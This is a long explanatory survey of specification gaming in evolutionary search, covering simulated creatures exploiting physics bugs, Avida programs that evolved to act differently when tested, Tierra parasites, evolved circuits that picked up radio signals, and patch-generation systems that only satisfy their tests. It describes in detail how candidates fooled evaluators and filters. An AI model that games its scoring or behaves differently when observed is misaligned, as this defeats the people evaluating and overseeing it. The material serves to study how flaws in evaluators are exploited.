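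A cell that hits the ground at speed $v$ can be as much as $vh$ below the surface when the simulator detects the contact. If the corrective force works like a stiff spring, the cell gains the energy of a compressed spring without having slowed down to compress it. As with the twitch, its total energy grows by a factor of up to $1 + h^2\omega^2$, where $\omega$ now depends on the stiffness of the spring and the mass of the cell. Doubling the time step $h$ quadruples the maximum energy gained.

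Like Eurisko's H59, which wrote its own name into the credit records, these robots affected how the system judged them. A mutation that removed cells from a robot's body also made the test of that body less accurate. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step, but did not change the distance score. They do not mention the episode in their own paper, which fits Lehman's remark that such fixes are seldom published.

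### Carbon atoms, lenses and rocks

Sims's creatures had networks for brains, and Cheney's had one as their genetic code. Other evolved designs involved no neural network anywhere.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy structure of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow, football-shaped molecule of 60 atoms. An evolutionary algorithm proposed arrangements of atoms, and the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms was used to score them. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not caught that case. The physicists had probably tested the model only at realistic distances between carbon atoms.

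The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next run again gave excellent energies, but by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. That difference makes the case better evidence than Krcah's pole that fixing one flaw can leave others for the same search to exploit. But Lehman and colleagues do not say which law the second run broke, and they cite no publication for the story.

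The lens case comes from published work on optical design. An earlier paper, using a non-evolutionary optimisation method, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. Christian Gagné and colleagues then applied an evolutionary algorithm to the problem and found a design that scored twice as well. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The optics were sound, and the specification set no limit on thickness, perhaps because no lens designer would think to include one.

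This case is a rare comparison of two search procedures on the same problem. The procedure that scored higher returned the useless design, as one would expect if stronger search exposes more flaws. But a single pair of results can't establish that, because the procedures may also have differed in where they started or how large a change they could make.

Experts can also reject a design that breaks no physical law and no written limit. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The score was a standard geological measure of how well the waves line up. The algorithm found layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. Many different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, and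 geologists rule out most of them using general knowledge that the score did not include.

### The Lehman collection

Most of these stories survive because Lehman and colleagues collected them in a paper published in *Artificial Life* in 2020. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors became co-authors.

It sorts the anecdotes into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers the falling creatures, Krcah's jumpers, the carbon, the lens, the rocks and the program-repair system GenProg. "Unintended debugging" covers the twitching swimmers, the shrinking robots, an aircraft brake that benefited from a numerical overflow and a player of the video game Q\*bert. The other two categories cover valid solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations and results that resemble living nature, so about half of the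 collection is not about exploits.

The boundaries depend on judgement. The carbon atoms appear among the misspecified scores, although the error was in a physical model. A six-legged robot is even harder to place. Antoine Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the fastest gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm produced one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution. A gait that doesn't use the feet may be useful, because Cully's team wanted a wide range of gaits so that a damaged robot could find one that still worked.

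Dharna and colleagues classify the same gait as an exploit. They compare it to the gait of a simulated humanoid whose designers had removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its feet almost entirely off the ground.

Such first-hand testimony is often good evidence both that an exploit existed and what caused it, since the person who saw the strange behaviour usually changed the simulator or the score and then saw whether the behaviour stopped. It is weaker on details, because some contributors were recalling work from twenty years earlier, and stories retold at conferences tend to get neater. The support also varies from case to case. Sims's 1994 method already included the settling period that stopped creatures from scoring by falling, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page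 about the project, has a video of "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating. The evidence for the carbon story is the testimony of those involved. The collection does not report how often exploits occur.

### Physics simulators in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on evolved robots describe precautions more often than exploits. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small two-wheeled robots, still describes the risk that controllers evolved in simulation will exploit the simulator's flaws. The researchers rebuilt the robot in the simulator PyBullet and verified each component before using it.

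Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, compared 30 search methods for designing the bodies of walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. They added damping to every joint and used an implicit integrator, which takes account of conditions at the end of a step as well as at its start. The simplest implicit integrator, applied to the swinging part above, divides the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at each step instead of multiplying it by that factor, so the error slows a twitch down. The simulation never became unstable in a check on 100 randomly generated bodies with eight limbs.

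That result is reassuring about random bodies, but Sims's first simulator also worked well for typical ones. A search concentrates on whatever scores best, so the winners are the bodies most worth checking. Even with stable physics, the score was only a rough guide. It measured how far a body travelled when its joints followed a fixed rhythm. When Debnath and Choudhury trained proper controllers for 31 of the bodies, the rank correlation between the fixed-rhythm and trained results was only about 0.36.

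Flaws like the one Cheney's robots used still exist in current engines. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) investigates robot tests in which objects suddenly flew away, including one where a robot arm had to put a can in a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes calculated that the can was about 2 cm deep inside the basket when the two surfaces were about 1.5 cm apart, and it threw the can out to correct the overlap. This happened because a fixed threshold made the engine mishandle the small triangles in thin walls. A fix reduced affected trials from 18 to 1 on that task and from 6 to 0 on another. The robot in those trials was following a script, so no search had selected the error, but a search that scored how far an object travels could easily do so.

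Reinforcement learning has produced similar exploits in MuJoCo. Dharna and colleagues retell how teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. As with the soft robots and their floor, the contact calculation let one solid object pass into another.

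*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a language model guided a search for three-dimensional solar panel designs. The first runs produced extremely high scores with structures whose upper tiers floated in the air, and with others that exploited the coarse grid of the optics simulator. The researchers then alternated between running the search, inspecting the top-scoring designs, and changing the score or the simulator. Because the search used a neural network, it adds no support for the weak claim, but its flaws resemble those in earlier cases. Nobody had written down an obvious requirement, as with the thick lens, and the simulator had a numerical shortcut that failed for unusual designs, as with the twitching swimmers.

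Some evaluators now test for impossible contacts directly. *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, includes nine families of puzzles with rigid interlocking parts. In these, the grader lets a part sink into another object by no more than 3 mm at any instant, or 2 mm for a quarter of a second. The researchers replayed 250 successful runs from 16 families. In most of these runs, the agent could read the simulator and the rule for success. The deepest overlap between two puzzle pieces was 1.22 mm, so none of these solutions depended on pushing one piece through another. The audit covered only successful runs, so it can't show how often an agent tried to force the pieces and failed.

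## Self-replicating programs that evaded a laboratory filter

Sims, Krcah and Cheney each wrote a formula to score candidates, and an algorithm copied the ones that scored best. In some other evolution experiments, the candidates are programs that copy themselves, and the fastest copiers become common without anyone writing a formula. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, tried to stop such programs from getting faster by testing every mutant and removing the improved ones. The programs evolved ways around two versions of his test before a third worked.

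### How Avida works

In 1993, Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined the physicist Chris Adami to develop Ofria's software, Avida. Each "organism" in it is a short program with its own simulated processor. Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that a program typically has 50 to 1,000 instructions, drawn from a standard set of 26. Some do arithmetic or comparisons on numbers held in three registers, some read inputs and write outputs, and others handle reproduction. To reproduce, a program reserves memory, copies its own instructions there one by one and splits off the copy. The copying instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one, and these errors are the mutations. The world has a fixed number of places, so a new program usually replaces an older one, which dies.

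Programs can also earn processor time. The default environment rewards nine logical operations on the input numbers. A program that outputs a correct result gains merit, a number that sets the speed of its processor. With twice the merit, it executes twice as many instructions in the same time. Its replication rate is therefore roughly

$$\text{replication rate} \propto \frac{\text{merit}}{\text{instructions executed per copy}}$$

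Total processor time is limited, so when one program gains time, the others lose it. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) explains that this creates strong selection for higher merit. But a program with high merit that fails to copy itself leaves no descendants, and programs in Avida are ranked only by how well they replicate.

The task rewards need an evaluator to check the outputs, and an early version was flawed because its inputs were 16-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values. Programs evolved to guess answers at random, which often took less time than working them out. The developers switched to 32-bit numbers, which have more than four billion possible values, and guessing was no longer worthwhile.

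### A test meant to stop improvement

Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. When most offspring carry a mutation, a slow program whose mutants still work can displace a fast one whose mutants mostly fail. To study this robustness to mutation separately from the advantage of performing tasks, Ofria wanted to prevent any mutation from raising the replication rate.

As Lehman and colleagues describe his method, the system paused at every mutation, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

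Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. A program that did not replicate was no faster than its parent, so these programs passed the test. They still replicated at full speed in the population, where the inputs varied.

Rejecting every mutant that failed to replicate would have blocked this trick with little other effect on the experiment, because a program that really can't replicate has no descendants anyway. But a program that just slowed down during the test would still have passed.

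In an earlier version of the story, which Ofria told to the magazine Discover (2005), the programs instead stopped processing numbers when he tested them. They would then have lost their rewards, but not necessarily their ability to replicate. Either behaviour would have beaten the test. Neither account gives the evolved code or the replication rates, so the details remain uncertain, but the main claim is better supported because it comes from the person who ran the experiment and found the fixed inputs.

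### What recognising the test amounts to

An Avida program "recognises" the test if the few numbers in its registers cause it to take a different execution path from its usual one. It has no representation of a test or an experimenter.

This can take very little code. One Avida instruction compares two registers and executes the next instruction only if their contents differ. Suppose a program does arithmetic on its inputs, and the result happens to match the number in another register when the inputs are the test numbers, but hardly ever otherwise. If the instruction after the comparison is a jump that the copying loop needs, the program will copy itself almost everywhere except in the test, without having to store the test numbers. This example is hypothetical and isn't the code that evolved in Ofria's experiment, but Avida programs have evolved much more complicated functions. In an experiment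 that Ofria and Wilke describe, 50 populations were rewarded for simple logical operations as well as a difficult one that takes at least 19 coordinated instructions, and 23 of them evolved the difficult one. It never appeared in 50 other populations that were rewarded for it alone.

The recognition doesn't have to be precise at first either. A program might stop replicating whenever its inputs have some property shared by the test numbers and a quarter of all other inputs. It would pass every test and lose a quarter of its opportunities to replicate in the population. If a mutation narrowed the property to the test numbers and one in a hundred other inputs, the program would replicate more often, and the test couldn't detect the improvement.

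The filter determined which improvements could spread, so no foresight is needed to explain the result. It removed mutations that made a program faster in both the test and the population, but let through those that made it faster only in the population. The first such mutation may have been a rare accident. But once a line of programs had stopped replicating in the test, any later improvement could pass as long as the stopping behaviour survived. This would explain why the rates were flat before they rose.

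Rare accidents also have many chances to happen in Avida. Ofria and Wilke report that a desktop computer of the time could run a population of 10,000 programs through 20,000 generations in a day, or about 200 million births. Ofria's experiment must have run more slowly, because it paused to test each mutant.

### Random inputs

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Programs had evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

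Suppose a program performs a task with probability $p$ wherever it is. It passes the test if it happens not to perform the task there, which has probability $1-p$. It then benefits in the population if it does perform the task, which has probability $p$. The chance of both is

$$p(1-p)$$

A program that always performs the task never passes the filter, and one that never performs it gains nothing. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and it peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half. Lehman and colleagues also use one half as their example but do not report which frequencies evolved.

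The formula is a simplification. It ignores the fact that a program can replicate without performing the task, only more slowly. If the task adds $b$ times the basic speed, and every offspring is a mutant and so has to take the test, a program's average success is proportional to

$$(1-p)(1+bp)$$

For $b$ greater than 1, this peaks at $p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2b}$. If the task makes a program five times as fast ($b = 4$), the best frequency is 0.375. If it only doubles the speed, the extra risk in the test cancels the gain, and the best frequency is zero. When few offspring are mutants, most of a survivor's descendants never face the test, so a frequency above one half can be advantageous. Even this version leaves out the comparison with the parent, whose measured speed may also depend on chance.

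Because the inputs were random, the programs did not need a random-number generator. A program that performed a task only when the first number was larger than the second would do so about half the time, using the same kind of conditional code as before. With fixed inputs, a condition could distinguish the test from the population almost perfectly, so a program that stopped in the test lost very little outside it. With random inputs, a program could lower its chance of being caught only by performing the task less often everywhere, so Ofria's fix made evasion less beneficial but still worthwhile.

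### Measuring the programs where they lived

Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria's last fix worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent while the population was running, rather than in a separate test, and eliminated any program that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Ofria was now measuring replication rates in the population itself, the only place where a program could benefit from replicating faster. Programs could no longer gain by behaving differently under observation, because he was observing the same behaviour that produced their descendants. Comparing each program with its ancestors, rather than only its parent, would also catch small gains that built up over several generations.

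Mutation and replication worked the same way throughout the experiment while Ofria changed the filter twice, so it comes close to a test of repairing the evaluator while keeping the search procedure fixed. The first two filters failed because they assessed a program by its behaviour outside the population. The exploits ended when he corrected that flaw, which is good evidence that the flaw caused them. The experiment is weaker evidence that evaluators contain many separate flaws, because both exploits used the same one.

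Unlike Sims's creatures, these programs were not selected for high scores on the measure they exploited. Ofria had added the test to hold selection back. Selection for replication alone was enough to produce programs that exploited the test's weaknesses, because an improvement could spread only if it passed the test.

### Parasites in Tierra

Avida grew out of an earlier system, Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes programs competing for processor time and for space in a memory of about 60,000 instructions. The programs had no assigned tasks or rewards. When the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began removing programs, generally the oldest first, although causing many errors moved a program closer to removal.

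An earlier attempt by Steen Rasmussen had collapsed because programs copied code into one another until no working self-replicators survived. In Tierra, only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read or run the code there. The protected layer that Lenat added to Eurisko likewise prevented code from being changed but not from being used.

Ray wrote the first program himself, with 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, and called a copying routine. The copying routine's marker was 1100 and the end marker was 1110, so flipping a single bit could turn the first into the second. A program with this mutation calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that stopped just short of the copying routine.

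These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they still searched for a routine with the marker 1100, up to a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory. If a complete program lay within that range, the short one ran its neighbour's copying routine and reproduced. It had an advantage over its host because it had to copy only 45 instructions instead of 80. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They harmed their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could not find a copying routine and died off, which let the hosts recover.

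Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions that could replicate only beside similar neighbours then appeared, followed by cheaters of 27 instructions that intercepted control as it passed between them. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

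Biologists would call this exploitation, but it isn't gaming, because there was no evaluator to overrate the parasites. Only replication counted, and the parasites really did replicate faster when hosts were plentiful. They also fit Ray's purpose, since he had built Tierra to let programs discover ways of exploiting one another that he would never have thought of. The parasites therefore show that selection can exploit an opening in the rules even when nobody has set a goal, but they are not evidence that search exploits imperfect scores. Avida prevents this kind of parasitism by default, because its programs cannot read or write one another's code.

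One of Ray's programs came closer to gaming the system itself. It appeared at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions and had an adaptation that doubled its share of processor time. Ray describes Tierra's scheduler as dividing that time fairly uniformly. If he intended that, the program exploited a flaw in the scheduler, although he reports it only as an adaptation.

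## Evolved circuits that used the physics of the chip and the room

Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots gained energy from errors in simulated physics. A physical experiment has no such errors, but its scoring can still reward unintended behavior. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits by building every candidate in real hardware and measuring its output. Some of the circuits worked only under conditions that nobody had specified, and a few scored well without doing the intended task.

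### A chip that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that users can rewire after manufacture by loading a file of settings. It contains a grid of cells that each compute a simple logical function, such as outputting a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The settings determine which function each cell computes and which neighbours it takes its inputs from.

Logic is a simplified description of what the cells do. Each cell is a small group of transistors whose output voltage takes a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to change. Digital designers usually add a clock, a regular pulse that controls when the cells read their inputs, so that the voltages have time to settle. If a circuit has no clock and has loops that feed a cell's output back to its input, its voltages can vary in ways that the logical description leaves out.

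In his 1996 conference paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson explains that he wanted to leave out the usual design constraints because engineers need them to keep a design understandable, while an evolutionary algorithm only needs to measure the result. He let the algorithm configure a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 × 64 cells. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which allows about $10^{542}$ different strings. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

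The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The ideal output was a steady 5 volts for one wave and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

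### The score and the useless wire

Each test consisted of ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave a reading $i_t$ for each tone $t$. If $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz tones, then apart from a constant factor

$$\text{score} = \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

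The score is high when the average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones, whichever tone has the higher one.

The constants $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$ were there to remove an exploit. A circuit that connects the input directly to the output doesn't distinguish the tones, and its two readings should be equal because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson's constants imply that a plain wire read about 0.7% higher at 1 kHz, which would have given it roughly 0.3% of a perfect score without the correction.

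Thompson found that with both constants set to 1, these useless circuits trapped the search in an "inescapable local optimum", a design that small changes can't improve. He therefore chose constants that gave the wire a score of zero before starting the successful run. The wire is a clear exploit, but Lehman and colleagues do not mention it in their retelling of the experiment.

Thompson had also tried a score that checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, but those runs failed. He stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements, because a random circuit is far from a solution.

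### Five thousand generations

The population had 50 circuits. In each generation the algorithm kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. A test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations meant about 250,000 tests and just over two weeks of testing. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
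|---|---|
| First | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

At generation 220, the output contained a ripple faster than the cells could switch between 0 and 1. Thompson concluded that the cells were acting as amplifiers in a network of feedback loops, not as logic gates. Selection had kept whatever voltages raised the score.

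The final circuit also handled frequencies that were not used to evolve it. Its output was a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz. From 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, it switched rapidly between the two voltages.

### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every route a signal could take to the output. About half of the cells and wires had no route to the output. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. The effects of fixing some cells were too small to detect in a single test but became noticeable when he fixed several together, so he also watched the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

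Only 32 cells had to stay active. A few of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. Holding one of those in the top left corner fixed had a small effect, such as occasional unwanted pulses or a slight delay before the output changed. Holding another fixed, at the bottom right, severely damaged performance. Its own output was unconnected, but two active connections to other cells passed through it.

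Thompson thought the grey cells probably interacted with their immediate neighbours, possibly through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues mention only electromagnetic coupling and present it as fact. Some popular versions say the circuit stops working altogether when the isolated cells lose power, but that was true of at most one of those cells.

The grey cells all lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and altering the signal delays in a simulation has a similar effect to interfering with the cells. This explains the cells' influence better than it explains how the circuit measures time. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell refer to a later analysis by Thompson and Layzell and suggest parasitic capacitance, the small unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge, as a possible explanation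 for the timing.

### Warmer, colder and elsewhere on the chip

The circuit had no time reference except the speed of its components, which varies with temperature. During evolution, the chip's case stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. So Lehman and colleagues exaggerate a little when they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

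They also say that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. For the 1996 paper, Thompson tested the final population on a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit in the new position. When he moved this population back, the best circuit lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly. The original circuit later performed worse on a second chip of the same model. It depended on the details of the silicon, but evolution could quickly adapt it to new ones.

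Thompson called this kind of over-specialisation the outstanding problem with the method. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance under all of them. This would change the evaluator by widening the conditions under which a circuit had to succeed, while keeping the same definition of success.

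### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal on its own. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but he wanted to avoid capacitors because large ones are hard to fit on a chip. His test system, the Evolvable Motherboard, used a grid of electronically controlled switches to connect plug-in components, which in this experiment were ten transistors.

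A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. In preliminary runs Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and found that the evolutionary process needed help to get started. He therefore rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. An instrument took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, and for frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Bigl(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\Bigr)$$

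Here $a$ is the average amplitude, $f$ the average frequency and $k$ a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, so it rewards a steady signal. A circuit scored only $a$ at 60 Hz or below. Layzell chose this limit to exclude hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply. He had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from the room, but mains hum was the only source he guarded against.

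Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Layzell examined some other high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope and found weak signals of about 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves apparently stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

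A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. Many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object. This sensitivity supports the claim that the circuits could pick up signals from the room, but it is weaker evidence that the signals came from the computers. Bird and Layzell do not report switching the computers off to check.

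In earlier experiments, Layzell found other circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because they used it as a path to zero volts. One of the circuits worked in simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded their switch settings, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if he set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think the circuits depended on some starting condition, such as stored charge, that only one switching order produced. Unplugging the iron presumably upset that condition.

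### Exploits and unstated conditions

All these circuits could fail if something in the room changed, so failure after a change doesn't show whether a circuit was an exploit. A better test is whether the circuit does what its designer wanted under the original conditions. Thompson's circuit told the two tones apart on the original chip at the usual temperature, but the radio did not generate an oscillation even in the original laboratory with the computers running.

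The radio is an exploit because it scored well only by receiving a signal that the scoring treated as one the circuit had generated. Thompson's circuit is not an exploit, because he wanted evolution to use the physics of the chip freely, and it did. Lehman and colleagues therefore list it among the unexpected but valid solutions.

A manufacturer might disagree and count the circuit as an exploit. Selling a million tone detectors would require a design that worked on every chip, indoors and out, so the manufacturer would regard a test on a single warm chip as a flawed evaluator. But this adds a requirement, and a wider set of tests, like the one Thompson planned, would be enough to enforce it. The radio needs a different fix, because moving the experiment to a quieter room would remove one signal, but the score would still reward amplifying any other.

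Lehman and colleagues compare Thompson's circuit with a program evolved on a system of Babak Hodjat's. The program had to select and forward the right input signal, but it seemed to have too few rules to do so. Hodjat's team suspected an exploit, tested every possible input and found no errors. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Like Thompson's circuit, it depended on something nobody had specified. The team could test it completely because its task had a finite number of inputs, but nobody could test Thompson's circuit in every possible room, at every temperature and on every chip.

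A designer can also change the purpose after seeing the result. Layzell's run scored circuits as oscillators, but Bird and Layzell present the radio it produced as a success in a different field, the study of how new senses evolve. They know of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in a comparable way, the electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask gave extra current as a reward to metal threads growing in a solution, and in about half a day they could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

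The radio is good evidence for the weak claim, because neither the circuits nor the search involved a neural network. It also shows that replacing a simulator with real hardware does not prevent gaming. The 20 runs are also relevant to the strong claim. They all used the same score, hardware and kind of search, and half produced a real oscillator, so a flaw that some circuits exploited did not determine the outcome of every run. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten ended with a radio.

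### Replications on current chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing the format of their configuration files. This halted most work of this kind until 2015, when programmers presented the format they had reverse-engineered for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used that format to revive the method in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021).

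In a first test, the same hand-made oscillator ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of nearly 6%. Circuits that rely on exact timing therefore have differences between chips to adapt to.

They then evolved an oscillator for a target frequency $f$, a task Thompson had set in 1995. A microcontroller counted the pulses $n$ in one second, and the score was

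$$\frac{1}{|f-n|}$$

The best circuit reached the maximum score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was a constant high voltage with dips at irregular intervals. The microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage recovered from a dip. In repeated measurements, the circuit's pulse rate missed the target by up to 100 pulses per second.

The formula helps explain how such a circuit could win. A count that is 4 pulses off earns 0.25 and one that is 50 off earns 0.02, however the pulses are spaced. A circuit with an unstable count can therefore get a top score from one lucky second. Unlike Layzell's score, this one had no penalty for unsteady frequency. Whitley and colleagues list the short test, the steep score and the density of modern chips among several possible causes. If they wanted a steady rhythm, the circuit is a mild exploit, since it produced roughly the right number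 of pulses but no regular oscillation.

The circuit also depended on the particular chip it evolved on. On two of three other iCE40s it produced no output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to zero. After they refrigerated the chip, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up. Testing on more chips during evolution might have produced a more robust circuit, but would not by itself have made the pulses regular.

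Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan later evolved a working tone discriminator on a modern FPGA, the iCE40, in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022). Their set-up could load over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier approaches. *Evolution in Materio* describes a version that used another physical material instead of an FPGA and had to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Its score was the percentage of samples on the correct side of a voltage threshold, similar to the kind of score that had failed for Thompson. Some of these attempts also failed, but at least one succeeded.

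Thompson's famous result came from a single run that took two to three weeks, which is too slow to repeat enough times to measure how often evolution finds an exploit. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolchain for the iCE40, offers six ways of selecting circuits and lets users score them by pulse count, by variation in voltage or by both. A researcher could use it to keep the pulse-counting score fixed, change the selection method, and count how often circuits that produce irregular pulses outscore real oscillators.

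## Automatic program repair by genetic, random and exhaustive search

Four program repair systems searched for fixes in different ways, but they worked on shared bugs and used the same kind of tests. For each system, most of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong.

### Four ways to look for a patch

Programmers check their code with a test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct results. A generate-and-validate repair system starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which the bug makes at least one test fail. It generates changes to the code, called patches, runs the tests on each patched version, and accepts a patch if every test passes. Programmers want a patch to remove the bug and leave everything else working, but the system can check only whether the tests pass.

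*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, which searches for patches by genetic programming. *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair* (Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest, 2012) describes a later version. Each candidate is a list of edits to a C program. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one existing statement with another, so GenProg never writes a new statement. It keeps 40 candidates per generation, combines parts of them, adds one random edit to each, and stops when a candidate passes every test or after ten generations or 12 hours.

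Suppose $P$ tests passed before the repair and $Q$ tests failed because of the bug. If a candidate passes $p$ of the first group and $q$ of the second, its score is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{P} + 2\,\frac{q}{Q}$$

The faulty program scores 1 and a program that passes every test scores 3. A patch that stops the failure but breaks half of the other tests scores 2.5, so selection favors it over the original program. Removing a feature that no test covers does not lower the score.

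*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes the other three systems, which are simpler. RSRepair uses GenProg's code for making and testing patches but tries them at random, with no selection between generations. AE works through every single-edit patch, skipping those it can recognise as equivalent to one it has already tried.

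Qi and colleagues built the fourth system, Kali, which only removes functionality. It can delete a statement, make a function return early, or force a condition to be always true or always false. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug and tries these changes on the top 500 in a fixed order. For each bug in their results, this gave fewer than 1,700 patches to try. Kali uses no population, random variation or learning.

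### What GenProg did to its tests

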